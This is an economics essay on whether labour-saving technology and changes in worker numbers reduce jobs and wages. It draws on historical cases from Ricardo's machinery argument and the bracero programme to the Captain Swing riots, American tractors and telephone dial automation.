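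Between 1806 and 1820, the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000, but their average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence (£1) to 99. Employment in the whole cotton industry rose from 274,000 to 336,000, while average pay, adjusted for prices, fell by about half. Counting jobs alone would therefore have missed most of the harm. Weavers could not easily leave the trade, since factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and no other industry nearby was booming.

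Acemoglu and Johnson connect this collapse with the power loom, but machines can't explain all of it. Average pay in the industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, yet Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. The large number of newcomers to an easy trade probably caused much of the early fall. The power loom must have mattered more later, when the number in use rose to about 14,000 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833.

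### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first held the optimistic view in its strongest form, and in 1819 he told Parliament that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". He later set out the reasoning behind this view in order to correct it. If a machine quadruples the stockings that each worker can make, and people buy only twice as many, half the stocking makers lose their jobs. But everyone gains from cheaper stockings, and the owner of the money that used to pay those workers will still want to earn a profit on it, so he will hire them to make something else. There will be something else to make because people's desire for goods other than food has no limit.

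Two years later, Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his main work, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that replacing labour with machines is often very harmful to workers, and that their own belief that this was so was "not founded on prejudice and error".

His example is an employer with £20,000 who produces food and other necessities. Buildings and tools take up £7,000 of the money, and £13,000 pays the year's wages. The workers produce necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the employer sets half of them to build a machine. At the end of that year the machine is worth £7,500, but the other half of the workers have produced only £7,500 of necessities. The employer takes the usual £2,000 and has £5,500 left to pay wages. If each worker earns £25 a year (a figure added here to make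 the effect on jobs visible), the result is:

| | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Workers employed | 520 | 520 | 220 |

The employer is exactly as rich as before, but £7,500 that used to pay wages has been spent on a machine. Both halves of the optimistic argument therefore fail. The money to rehire the 300 workers is no longer available, and necessities are not more plentiful, because output has halved.

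In Ricardo's example the machine leaves profit unchanged, so why would anyone build it? Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, looked for assumptions under which Ricardo's figures would hold. In one version, the machine suits only some of the better farmland. Farmers adopt it expecting extra profit, but the gain then goes to their landlords as higher rent. If the landlords spend that rent on goods made without machines, some of the lost jobs return. Rents would have to rise by £8,250 a year to restore them all. Freni and Salvadori needed strong assumptions to reproduce the example, but they argue that these serve to isolate the effect and don't show that it is rare.

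Ricardo hedged his conclusion heavily. He wrote that he had supposed a sudden invention for clarity, whereas real inventions come gradually and are mostly funded from new savings instead of money that already pays wages. He added that cheaper goods would let employers save more and hire again, and that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad, so that it no longer employed anyone at home. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, notes that readers have never agreed about the chapter. Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch took it as support for workers' opposition to machines, while John Stuart Mill and John Hicks took it as the answer to that opposition.

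Nobody knows exactly why Ricardo changed his mind. The writer John Barton had put a similar argument to him in 1817, and Ricardo rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded him, especially the distress of the handloom weavers, which he would have heard about on a parliamentary committee on poor relief. The dates fit, but this is an inference. In a letter of June 1821 he went further than in the chapter and wrote that if machines could do everything workers did, "there would be no demand for labor", which is the worry in the last row of the table above.

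### Samuelson's defence

About a century later, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell gave what became the standard answer to Ricardo. He argued that if wages can fall, employers will rehire the displaced workers, so total output will rise. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, sides with Wicksell, but adds the condition that innovation benefits everyone if schemes for sharing profits accompany it. Without such schemes, workers in Wicksell's account keep their jobs by accepting lower pay.

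Paul Samuelson's textbook taught generations of students to reject the lump-of-labour fallacy, but he also thought Ricardo was right in his main claim, that machinery can hurt workers. Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, showed that a new machine can lower wages and even reduce total output. The second result depends on Ricardo's belief that the population shrinks when wages fall below subsistence. With fewer workers, total output can fall even though landlords and owners of capital receive more.

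Samuelson (1994) gives a simpler example in *La Falacia Clásica Clásica*. Corn is the only product, and growing it takes land and labour in fixed proportions. To add numbers to his example, suppose 100 acres need 100 workers. An invention then halves the labour each acre needs, so 50 workers can grow the whole crop. There is no more land for the other 50 and nothing else for them to make. They offer to work for less, and since an extra worker now adds nothing to the crop, competition pushes everyone's wage towards zero. The harvest is the same size, but the landowners get nearly all of it.

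The amount of work in Samuelson's example is fixed, but he derives this from the shortage of land and the lack of any other use for labour rather than assuming it. He therefore meets Layard's demand for an account of what determines output. A critic has to dispute those conditions, which is easy to do for the American economy. Land was plentiful for most of the nineteenth century, and people who left farming had plenty of other things to make.

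Samuelson rejected the rest of Ricardo's reasoning. Ricardo thought the harm came from turning money for wages into machinery, but Samuelson showed that an invention which replaces machines with raw materials can hurt workers just as much, and that a machine which replaces land can raise their wages. He also accepted that technical change since 1750 has raised real wages. His defence shows, without any error in logic, that machines can make workers poorer in a competitive economy, but he did not estimate how often this happens. The part about a shrinking population is also of little relevance to rich countries today, though the fall in wages does not depend on it.

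### The opposite mistake

Suppose an economy has 100 jobs and a machine takes over 30 of them. Someone who commits the fallacy predicts that 70 will remain. Refuting the argument removes the reason for expecting 70, but the total could still settle at 85, 100 or 120. It could also fall below 70 if the people who lost their wages stop buying from everybody else. An optimist needs another premise to conclude that there will be enough work.

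Some writers have claimed that easier production can never injure workers. In 1827 McCulloch, looking back at Rasbotham's pamphlet, called the idea that it could "groundless and absurd". At the time, handloom weavers were earning less than half what they had earned twenty years before. McCulloch's evidence was that cotton employment had grown from under 30,000 to nearly a million, a figure far above the 336,000 that Acemoglu and Johnson give for 1820.

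The St. Louis Fed article argues that other industries are guaranteed to grow when one declines because human wants are infinite. Even if they are, a want creates a job only when someone can pay to satisfy it and the work requires a person. The article later gives a more careful account, acknowledging that some workers lose out. It explains that if wages are too high for everyone to find work, either wages will fall or productivity will rise until employers want to hire everyone. That is a reason to expect jobs in the long run, but not good pay, since the handloom weavers had jobs and were still poorly paid.

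The historical record is a much better argument for optimism than this logic. After farming shrank, most people who wanted work found it, and wages rose enormously. But these gains sometimes took a very long time. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages across the British economy were roughly flat from the end of the 1700s into the 1820s, and they cite other historians' judgement that wages took longer than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity. When displaced workers did find other jobs, there was a particular reason. Spinners, for example, found work as weavers because yarn had become cheap. Anyone who expects the same after the next machine needs to explain what will create the new jobs and what they will pay.

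## What happens to jobs when workers or hours are added or taken away?

If the amount of work were fixed, every worker who left would open a job for somebody else, and every newcomer would take somebody's job. Economists can test this because governments have sometimes suddenly changed the number of workers or the length of the working week. The most relevant case comes from American farms.

### The end of the bracero programme

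Between 1942 and 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let Mexican labourers, called braceros, do seasonal work in the US, mostly on farms and usually for six weeks to six months at a time. Critics said that braceros held down wages and took jobs from Americans, and in 1961 President Kennedy agreed. His administration made braceros much more expensive to hire from March 1962, and the programme ended on 31 December 1964. In that last year 179,298 braceros came, down from a peak of 459,850 in 1956. Accounts often use the peak figure when they say that ending the programme excluded nearly half a million workers.

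Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz soon reported that tens of thousands of jobs had gone to Americans. His evidence was that the number of domestic seasonal workers rose in California, Michigan and Texas between 1964 and 1965. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, point out that he never checked whether the number had also risen in states without braceros.

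They made that comparison using monthly counts of farm workers from government archives. They measured each state's exposure by the share of its seasonal farm workers who were Mexican in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, the share was at least 20 percent. Another 17 states had a few braceros and 23 had none. If the policy worked, farm wages and domestic employment should have risen more in the exposed states than elsewhere.

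Wages did not rise faster in the states most exposed to the exclusion of braceros. Between 1964 and 1969, they rose by about 14 percent both in the six most exposed states and in the 17 with a few braceros, and by about 21 percent in the states with none, according to NBER Digest's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017).

Clemens and colleagues also used standard theory to predict how much wages would rise in a state where braceros had been 30 percent of the workforce. The predicted rise was about 12 percent if farmers could change nothing, and about 3 percent if they could buy more equipment but not change their methods or crops. The main estimate implies a fall of about 1 percent in such a state, with a margin of error from a 4 percent fall to a rise of just under 2 percent. The lack of a rise is more striking if braceros earned less than other workers, because their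 departure alone would then have raised the average wage.

The evidence on jobs is weaker. Domestic employment rose briefly in the exposed states between 1964 and 1966, but it also rose in states that had never had braceros. In a state where braceros had been 30 percent of the workforce, replacing them all would have required about 43 percent more domestic workers. The estimate for the whole period is a fall of about 12 percent, but its margin of error extends to a rise of 22 percent. The results are evidence against full replacement, but domestic workers could have taken up to about half of the braceros' jobs without the study detecting it.

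Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, reviewed the version published in 2018 and called its conclusion "tentative at best" because of problems with the data. In their *Comment on Kaestner* (2020), Clemens and colleagues replied that he had not reanalysed their public data and that their paper already contained the checks he wanted. His criticism seems fair for employment but less so for wages, where the estimates are precise enough to rule out even a 3 percent rise.

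The two sides also disagree about whether unauthorised workers replaced the braceros. If they did, the workforce would hardly have shrunk, and the farm surveys would have missed them. Replacement on a large scale looks unlikely, however, because the Mexican government recorded about as many braceros returning in 1964 as leaving, and American border arrests barely rose over the next few years.

### Tomatoes, lettuce and the ceiling on wages

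Growers had other ways to manage without braceros, most clearly in the Californian tomato harvest. At the University of California, Davis, Jack Hanna bred a tough tomato that ripened evenly, and Coby Lorenzen designed a machine to pick it. The harvester cut the plants at ground level and shook off the fruit, while about twelve people rode on it to sort the tomatoes. According to *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (Huffman, 2012), the harvester reduced harvest labour from 5.3 hours a ton to 2.9.

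The machine was on sale by 1961, but few growers bought it until they were about to lose the braceros. The figures below are for California's processing tomatoes. Those for 1963 and 1968 come from de la Peña (2013), and the rest come from The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021).

| Year | Share of the crop picked by machine (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5 |
| 1963 | 1 |
| 1965 | 20 |
| 1966 | 70 |
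| 1968 | 95 |
| 1970 | 99.9 |

Clemens and colleagues found no comparable jump in Ohio, which had hardly any braceros. Ohio is the only other state with suitable records, so this is a single comparison, but the timing in California is hard to explain without the end of the programme.

A simplified version of their model shows why wages did not rise. Suppose that owning and running a harvester costs $3.60 for each ton it picks, before sorters' pay. At a wage of $1.50 an hour, picking a ton costs $7.95 either by hand or by machine, including sorters' pay. If pickers become scarce and ask for $1.60, growers switch to the machine. Until most growers have switched, a shortage of workers speeds up mechanisation and does little to raise pay. The people who wanted to exclude the braceros could have expected higher wages without believing in a fixed amount of work, because ordinary supply and demand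 also predicts that scarce workers earn more. They overlooked how easily growers could do without pickers.

Other crops had no such machine. After 1964, production of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers fell in the exposed states compared with the others, and stayed lower for years. Foreign workers had supplied 55 percent of the labour in lettuce. So some of the work that braceros had done disappeared. While the programme was running, growers had planted more crops that needed cheap hand labour, according to the Wilson Center's *Mexican Braceros and US Farm Workers*.

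The shortage also encouraged inventors. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2020) compares American harvesting patents for crops that had relied heavily on foreign workers with those for crops that had not. After 1964 the number of patents rose 92 percent more for the first group, and the difference lasted for at least fifteen years. The sample has only 16 crops, but the result holds under several ways of matching patents to crops.

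A policy meant to help American farm workers therefore gave growers a reason to hire fewer of them. Carlisle-Cummins (2015), who campaigns for small farms, cites an estimate in *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* that 32,000 farm workers lost their jobs in the harvester's first five years. She does not say how many of those jobs braceros had held, so it is unclear how many Americans lost work to the machine.

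### The Cubans who came to Miami

In April 1980 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave for the United States from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 went within a few months, and roughly half settled in Miami, where they increased the labour force by 7 percent. Castro's decision had nothing to do with Miami's job market, so the city is a better test of how extra workers affect jobs than places that attract immigrants because they are booming.

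In *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, Card (1989) compared Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa–St. Petersburg. Miami's unemployment rate rose from 5.0 to 7.1 percent between April and July 1980, but unemployment in Florida and the country as a whole followed a similar path. He found no sign that the Mariel immigrants had reduced wages or raised unemployment among white or black workers over the next five years. Unemployment among Miami's Cubans did rise by about 3 percentage points, which he could attribute to joblessness among the new arrivals.

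Borjas, in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017), argued that Card had averaged over too many kinds of worker. About 60 percent of the newcomers had not finished high school, so they increased the number of workers in Miami without a high-school diploma by 18 percent. Borjas found that wages fell by 10 to 30 percent for non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 in this group.

But before 1990 the yearly survey he used included only about 20 of these men in Miami. Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov used a broader sample and found no fall in wages. Borjas objected that their sample included teenagers still at school, Hispanic immigrants who arrived after 1980, and women, whose share of the workforce was changing. In *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, Clemens and Hunt (2019) explained the disagreement differently. The share of black men in the small Miami samples rose sharply just after the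 boatlift, which could make wages appear to fall because black men earned less on average.

The Miami data cover so few people that they probably cannot settle what happened to the wages of the least educated workers. They are much better evidence about jobs, because a 7 percent increase in the number of workers did not put 7 percent of the others out of work. Even if Borjas is right, his result does not support the idea that the amount of work is fixed, since employers may well hire more people when wages fall.

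### Shorter hours in Germany and France

If the total hours of work were fixed, cutting the standard week from 40 hours to 39 would create about 2.6 percent more jobs. From 1985, West German unions negotiated shorter weeks in one industry after another, partly in the hope of creating jobs. Hunt (1999), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, used the differences in timing between industries to estimate the effects. Each hour cut from the standard week reduced the hours people actually worked by almost an hour, and hourly pay rose enough to roughly protect their earnings. She found no convincing gain in employment, and possibly a loss.

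France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, with no loss of monthly pay for workers on the minimum wage. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2002) compared people who had been working 40 hours with similar people who were already working 36 to 39. It estimated that between 2 and 4 percent of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the cut. But it followed only people who were already employed, so it would miss any new workers firms hired to fill the lost hours.

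When France later moved from a 39-hour week to 35 hours, the same arithmetic implied about 11 percent more jobs. By official estimates, the reform created roughly 350,000, or about 2 percent of private employment, but the government had also cut payroll taxes for firms that adopted the shorter week. *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy* (Chemin and Wasmer, 2009) compares the rest of France with Alsace-Moselle, where hours fell by less because employers could count two extra local holidays towards the reduction. Employment grew no faster in the rest of France, where the cut was larger.

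In all three cases the hourly cost of labour rose, at least for many workers. The results therefore count against simply dividing up the existing hours. They are less relevant to Walker's case for a shorter week, which depends on output per hour rising enough to cover most of the extra cost.

### Later retirement and blocked careers

Gruber and Wise (2010), in *Social Security Programs and Retirement around the World*, brought together studies of 12 rich countries and found no sign that young people lose jobs when more older people stay in work. If anything, employment in the two groups rose and fell together. Booms help workers of all ages, which may hide some competition between them, but if each older worker took a young person's job, the pattern should have been very different.

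Studies of individual firms have found conflicting effects on young workers. In December 2011, during a debt crisis, Italy suddenly raised its pension age, by several years for some workers. *A Clash of Generations?* (Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen, 2016) used social security records to count how many employees in each firm had to postpone retirement, and found that firms with more of them hired fewer young people. *Workforce Aging, Pension Reforms, and Firm Outcomes* (Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter, 2021) studied the same reform but found that a 10 percent increase in older workers led firms to employ 1.8 percent more people under 35.

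Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2023) found in *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* that delayed retirements slowed the pay growth and promotions of younger coworkers, but only in firms with few opportunities for promotion. This may help explain why results differ between firms. If a firm needs one head of accounts and she stays for another four years, her deputy has to wait or leave, whereas a growing firm can create a second senior post.

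The total amount of work in an economy is not fixed, but the number of openings in a particular firm or occupation can be nearly fixed for some years. A young Italian who says older workers are blocking his way may be right about his own employer, even though early retirement would not reduce unemployment across the country. The bracero case shows that openings in an occupation can also disappear when workers leave.

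### How a machine differs from a newcomer

None of these studies shows what happens when machines take over people's work. A Cuban who found a job in Miami spent part of his wage on rent, food and haircuts, which provided income for other people in the city. A machine has no wage to spend, which probably helps explain why American areas where industrial robots were installed lost jobs while Miami absorbed its newcomers.

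Braceros were closer to machines in this respect, since they mostly lived in isolated camps and spent little of their pay in the United States. Excluding them removed labour but little local demand, yet there is no clear sign that Americans gained jobs. But growers partly replaced the braceros with machines, so this does not tell us what would happen if a large amount of labour that spends nothing were added.

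Machines can also keep getting cheaper and better. In the mid-1970s, electronic colour sorters helped cut the labour needed to harvest a ton of tomatoes from 2.9 hours to 0.4. If the improved machine in the example above still cost $3.60 a ton, growers would switch to it if wages were above about 73 cents an hour, compared with $1.50 before. They could therefore switch even if the number of workers stayed the same.

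San suggests that automation may partly limit itself. If AI displaces workers and wages fall, inventors have less to gain from replacing the workers who remain. Job losses would then slow, but only because those workers were paid less.

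## What happened to displaced farm workers and their children?

The research on braceros counts workers by state and crop, so it doesn't show what happened to individual pickers. Tracing individual workers is impossible for most of farming's history. For English farm labourers around 1830, the best substitute for tracing them is a record of where they rioted.

### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

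Threshing by hand with flails provided up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). A landowner from Canterbury reported that his parish, which had no machines, had 23 barns where at least 15 men would find threshing work until May. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. Women and boys could run the machines, so the men who had threshed by hand often did not get even the few jobs that remained.

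In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting and machine-breaking. People called them the Captain Swing riots, after the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

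The riots had other possible causes besides the machines, including a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. To measure the machines' effect, Caprettini and Voth located them using newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of the others. But farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless, which would make this comparison understate the effect.

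Differences in soil help to test whether threshing machines caused unrest. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because the country's heavy clays held water and were hard to work. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Heavy soil did not predict unrest before 1830, and it was not associated with differences in population density, spending on the poor or the share of workers in farming. So if parishes with more heavy soil had fewer riots once the machines had spread, the likely reason is that they had fewer machines.

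Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about 0.21 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil, a large difference when the average was 0.31. Caprettini and Voth convert this into 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots for each machine, but that estimate is probably too high because the advertisements they used to count machines missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had an advertisement mentioning one. If the advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how many riots each one caused.

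In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the association between threshing machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the more distant half. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Both results are only correlations, because the soil method is too imprecise for smaller groups of parishes. But they make sense, since a man who could go to a mill town or who had a cow lost less when machines took over the threshing.

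Unemployment figures from 1834 for about 600 parishes fit this account. Unemployment averaged 12.8 percent in winter and 6.7 percent in summer. The winter rise was larger in parishes with threshing machines, but summer unemployment was no different. Some of the men who used to thresh had apparently still not found other winter work.

### Midwestern farm workers and their sons

Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, followed individual men as tractors spread, matching those living in the Midwest in 1910 with their 1930 and 1940 census records by name, birth year and birthplace.

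Eisner predicted each county's tractors from the share of its farmland under wheat, rye and hay in 1910, before anyone mass-produced tractors. She relied on Gross's finding that early tractors suited small grains much better than row crops like corn. Using actual tractor numbers would have been misleading, because more productive farms probably bought tractors sooner. She then compared farm workers with other workers in the same county, and checked whether the gap between them was wider in counties with more predicted tractors. She did the same for boys under 18 who lived on farms and boys who did not.

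The table gives the estimated effect of one extra tractor per 100 acres of farmland, in percentage points except for wages. An asterisk marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

| | Farm workers, by 1930 | Farm workers, by 1940 | Farm boys, by 1930 | Farm boys, by 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | −15.7 | −3.9 | +8.0* | −0.7* |
| Out of the labour force | +19.0 | +4.4 | −2.5* | +0.5* |
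| Works in farming | +1.0* | +6.3 | +38.3 | +33.1 |
| Works in manufacturing | −2.3 | −5.5 | +0.4* | −9.9 |
| Moved to another county | −1.0* | +0.4* | −7.7* | −7.7 |
| Has some high-school education | | −2.7* | | −14.6 |
| Yearly wage income | | −$185 | | −$428 |
| Non-wage income above $50 | | +6.8 | | +16.1 |

These effects look enormous because one tractor per 100 acres is a very large difference. A county with ten percentage points more of its land under small grains had only about 0.026 more tractors per 100 acres by 1930. That difference implies that the share of incumbent farm workers with a job was about 0.4 percentage points lower.

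The incumbent workers who lost employment left the labour force; they did not go into factories or move away in greater numbers. Eisner's explanation is that the tractor changed the skills a farm needed, and older men found it hard to learn new ones. But her farm workers include farmers as well as hired hands, so the estimates cannot distinguish a farmer who left the labour force at sixty and rented out his fields from a farmhand who gave up looking for work. The smaller effects in 1940 are also hard to interpret, partly because some of the older men had died by then.

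Farm boys in counties with more tractors were more likely to become farmers or farm workers, and by 1940 they were less likely to have left the county. This is the opposite of the usual story, in which farmers' sons leave for the city because of tractors. They also had less schooling and earned lower wages. This doesn't prove that they were poorer, since a farmer lives mainly on farm earnings and may have no wage. The 1940 data show only whether a man's non-wage income exceeded $50, so they don't distinguish a farmer who made $60 from one who made $3,000. Eisner concludes that the effect on the boys' welfare is ambiguous.

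She also reports two problems with the method. Using each of the three crops separately to predict tractors should produce similar estimates, but in many of the comparisons it does not. And when she ran the analysis on the years 1900 to 1910, when there were almost no tractors, she still found sizeable "effects" on whether men had work. Some of the changes attributed to tractors in the table therefore probably began before tractors came into use.

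*Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?* (Eisner, 2019), an earlier draft with a similar design, found much more movement off the land. For each farm resident exposed to tractors, 0.4 farm residents had moved off the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940, while manufacturing gained 0.2 jobs. Both results could be right if the draft's figures describe local totals, because a county's farm population also falls when daughters leave or fewer newcomers arrive, and the later study follows only men who were already there. But both versions use the same idea and censuses, so the difference is a reason to be cautious about both.

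### When other industries were not hiring

Between 1930 and 1933 the American farm population grew by 2 million, which undid the decline of the previous decade. People who had lost work in towns moved to farms, often in the state where they were born, and farm people stopped leaving for towns.

Boone and Wilse-Samson studied where displaced farm workers went in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*. They linked the 1930 and 1940 census records of 9.3 million men, and the 1940 census also asked where people had lived in 1935. They used the slope of the land as a stand-in for mechanised farming, since tractors and combines work best on flat fields. Rural counties with an average slope ten percentage points steeper had 5 percent more growth in their farm population between 1930 and 1935.

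People left the flat, mechanised areas even while the total farm population was growing. A typical difference in slope made farm residents on the flatter land about 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave their county. But they were no more likely to leave farming, and many went to other, less productive farms. In the hilly counties, the value of vegetables that families grew for themselves rose faster and farms relied more on family labour. Farms there did not hire more workers, so people seem to have gone there for food and shelter rather than wages.

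The people who left the flat land could have grown vegetables there just as well, but much of it belonged to others. Farm population fell most in counties with many tenant farmers, and men who owned their farm homes were much less likely to leave.

In the 1920s flat and hilly counties showed no such difference, even though farmers had nearly one million tractors by 1930 and had bought most of them that decade. This is good evidence that the effect of farm machines on workers depends heavily on whether other industries are hiring, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tractor itself. Flat farms were also larger and sold more of what they grew, so the collapse in crop prices may have hurt them more. Boone and Wilse-Samson found similar results after allowing for the mix of crops, but they treat slope as a measure of modern commercial farming as a whole.

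The economist Joseph Stiglitz and several co-authors argued in 2012 that farm productivity was one reason the Depression was so deep and long. In their account, people bought little more food when it got cheaper, so larger harvests lowered farmers' incomes. Farmers then bought fewer manufactured goods, and factories had less reason to hire the workers that farms no longer needed. Those workers also could not easily move, so they stayed on the land and kept farm incomes low.

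Boone and Wilse-Samson, who thank Stiglitz for his advice, consider their results consistent with this theory. They show that displaced workers got stuck, which is one step in the argument, but not that this prolonged the slump for everyone else. The farm population also fell by 1.5 million between the start of the 1920s and 1927, and many of those workers found jobs elsewhere in the economy. Most economists mainly blame bank failures and the fall in the money supply. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland attribute much of the 1933 recovery to a rise in farm prices after the United States left the gold standard. That supports the link between farm incomes and the wider economy, but it also suggests that a change in monetary policy could raise those incomes even with the tractors still in use. Farm productivity may well have made the Depression worse, but nobody has shown that it was a major cause.

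### Black sharecroppers and the cotton picker

Much of the Great Migration, the movement of Black Southerners to the North and West, came too early for the mechanical cotton picker to have caused it. A popular account holds that the machine drove Black sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop, out of the South, but the first wave of migration took place between the First World War and the Depression. PRINT's *Lessons From Cotton’s Slow-Motion Robot Takeover* reproduces a 1928 article in which an Atlanta cotton broker was still describing the "many fantastic efforts" to find a better way to pick cotton. Northern factory jobs and the wish to escape segregation and violence explain the first wave far better than machines do.

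Sometimes workers left before farms mechanised. Eisner cites research by Hornbeck and Naidu on the great Mississippi flood of 1927, after which many Black residents left the Mississippi Delta. Landowners in the flooded areas then bought more tractors.

In the 1930s the federal government gave landowners another reason to do without sharecroppers. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, part of the New Deal, it paid farmers to plant less. A smaller cotton crop needed fewer families to tend it, and a landowner who got rid of a tenant no longer had to share the payment with him. Boone and Wilse-Samson cite evidence from Fishback, Horrace and Kantor that places with higher payments lost more people through migration. The share of American farms with a tractor also rose in the 1930s, from 16.8 to 32.4 percent. Landowners could spend the payments on tractors, so it is difficult to say how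 many tenants left because of the payments and how many because of the tractors. The mechanical cotton picker can't have been responsible, because it was not yet a commercial success.

Few of the people who lost their farms in these years could move north for a job. Of the Black men in the South who changed county between 1930 and 1935, only 14 percent went north. Many northerners moved south. Among Black men in the North who moved to a farm in those years, about two thirds moved to one in the South. In the late 1930s, more Black men in the linked records moved south than north. Some of these apparent moves are false matches between different men with the same name, but the pattern is far too strong for such errors to explain.

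The second wave began when war industries started hiring in the 1940s. Machines still picked only a small part of American cotton in 1950, so the picker could not have started this wave either. It probably displaced many people in the 1950s and 1960s, when it spread across the South. But growers also had more reason to buy pickers once workers had left for better pay, so the dates alone cannot show how much of the later migration the machine caused.

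### Norway's milkmaids

Women did almost all the hand milking in Norway, and in dairy districts young women typically did it between the ages of 16 and 25, before they married. Milking machines spread quickly after the government lifted import restrictions on farm equipment in 1951. The economists Philipp Ager, Marc Goñi and Kjell Salvanes tracked about 725,000 Norwegians to study the effects, and the American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026) summarises their results.

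One part of the study follows people who turned 16 in 1970 for the next 25 years. Its estimates compare a district where every farm has a milking machine with one where no farm does. In the first five years, women from the mechanised district ranked 4 to 13 places lower on a 100-place income scale. The gap began to reverse after about 15 years. After 20 to 25 years, women from the mechanised district ranked higher and had gained about 5 places relative to men.

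Young women gained because many of them moved to towns, which they did more often than men. There they were more likely to get a degree and a skilled job, particularly in the growing public and service sectors. Part of the early fall in their income may have been due to studying, since students earn little.

This is probably the best outcome of any case here, but it took a long time and depended on good alternatives. Norway had universities these women could attend and a public sector that was hiring. The women who turned 16 in 1970 had mostly lost a job they might have taken rather than one they already had. Their gains therefore don't show how a forty-year-old who had milked cows all her life would have fared.

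### Telephone operators

Telephone automation offers a clearer comparison between workers already in the job and those who came later, because the equipment did one well-defined job and arrived in each smaller city almost all at once. In 1920 women at switchboards connected almost every American call by hand. Over the next twenty years AT&T replaced most local operators in over half of the network with equipment that let callers dial directly. The timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, got it in 1939.

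Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to study cities of up to 100,000 people. When dial service arrived, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Because women's names often changed when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to track individuals. They compared operators in cities with dial service to operators in cities without it, and to similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

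Ten years after dial service arrived, women who had been operators at the time were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would have been without it. Many would have left the job anyway, so this was a drop of about a third. Other jobs in the telephone industry offset only about one percentage point of the loss. Those still working were in occupations with typical pay about 5 percent lower than in the occupations they would otherwise have held.

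Older operators lost the most. Among women over 25, dial service lowered the chance of still being an operator by 12 to 14 percentage points and the chance of having any job by about 7. So roughly half of the older women who lost operator work did other work, and the rest stopped working. The effects on younger operators' employment were smaller and less certain.

Girls who reached working age after the switch did much better. Telephone work had disappeared for many of them, but the employment rate of women aged 16 to 25 hardly changed. More of them became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed any before, and more became waitresses. Their occupations paid about 1 percent less on average. The employment result is not conclusive, because its margin of error includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The recovery was weaker during the Depression, much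 as it was for displaced farm workers.

Unlike farm workers, telephone operators were mostly young women in towns, and many planned to work for only a few years. Telephone work made up about 2 percent of young women's jobs in these cities, while whole counties depended on farming. The loss of operator jobs should therefore have been easier to absorb, which makes the older operators' losses stronger evidence that displacement can harm workers.

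### New generations or retraining?

The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Is This Time Different?* argues that displaced workers have historically learned new skills for jobs in growing industries, though the transition can be painful. Some did. In a 1933 government report that Feigenbaum and Gross cite, 18 of 78 displaced telephone operators were back with the company a year later, and 33 had found work elsewhere, for instance in shops, offices and factories. Many of them had spent time unemployed and ended up on lower pay.

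A change of job doesn't show that a worker retrained, and none of these studies recorded who took a course or learned a trade after losing work. Retraining may have helped some people, but if it had been the main way workers adjusted, we would expect many older workers to have moved into jobs as good as the ones they lost. Instead, Eisner finds that workers already in farming mostly left the labour force, and displaced operators tended to stop working or take worse-paid jobs.

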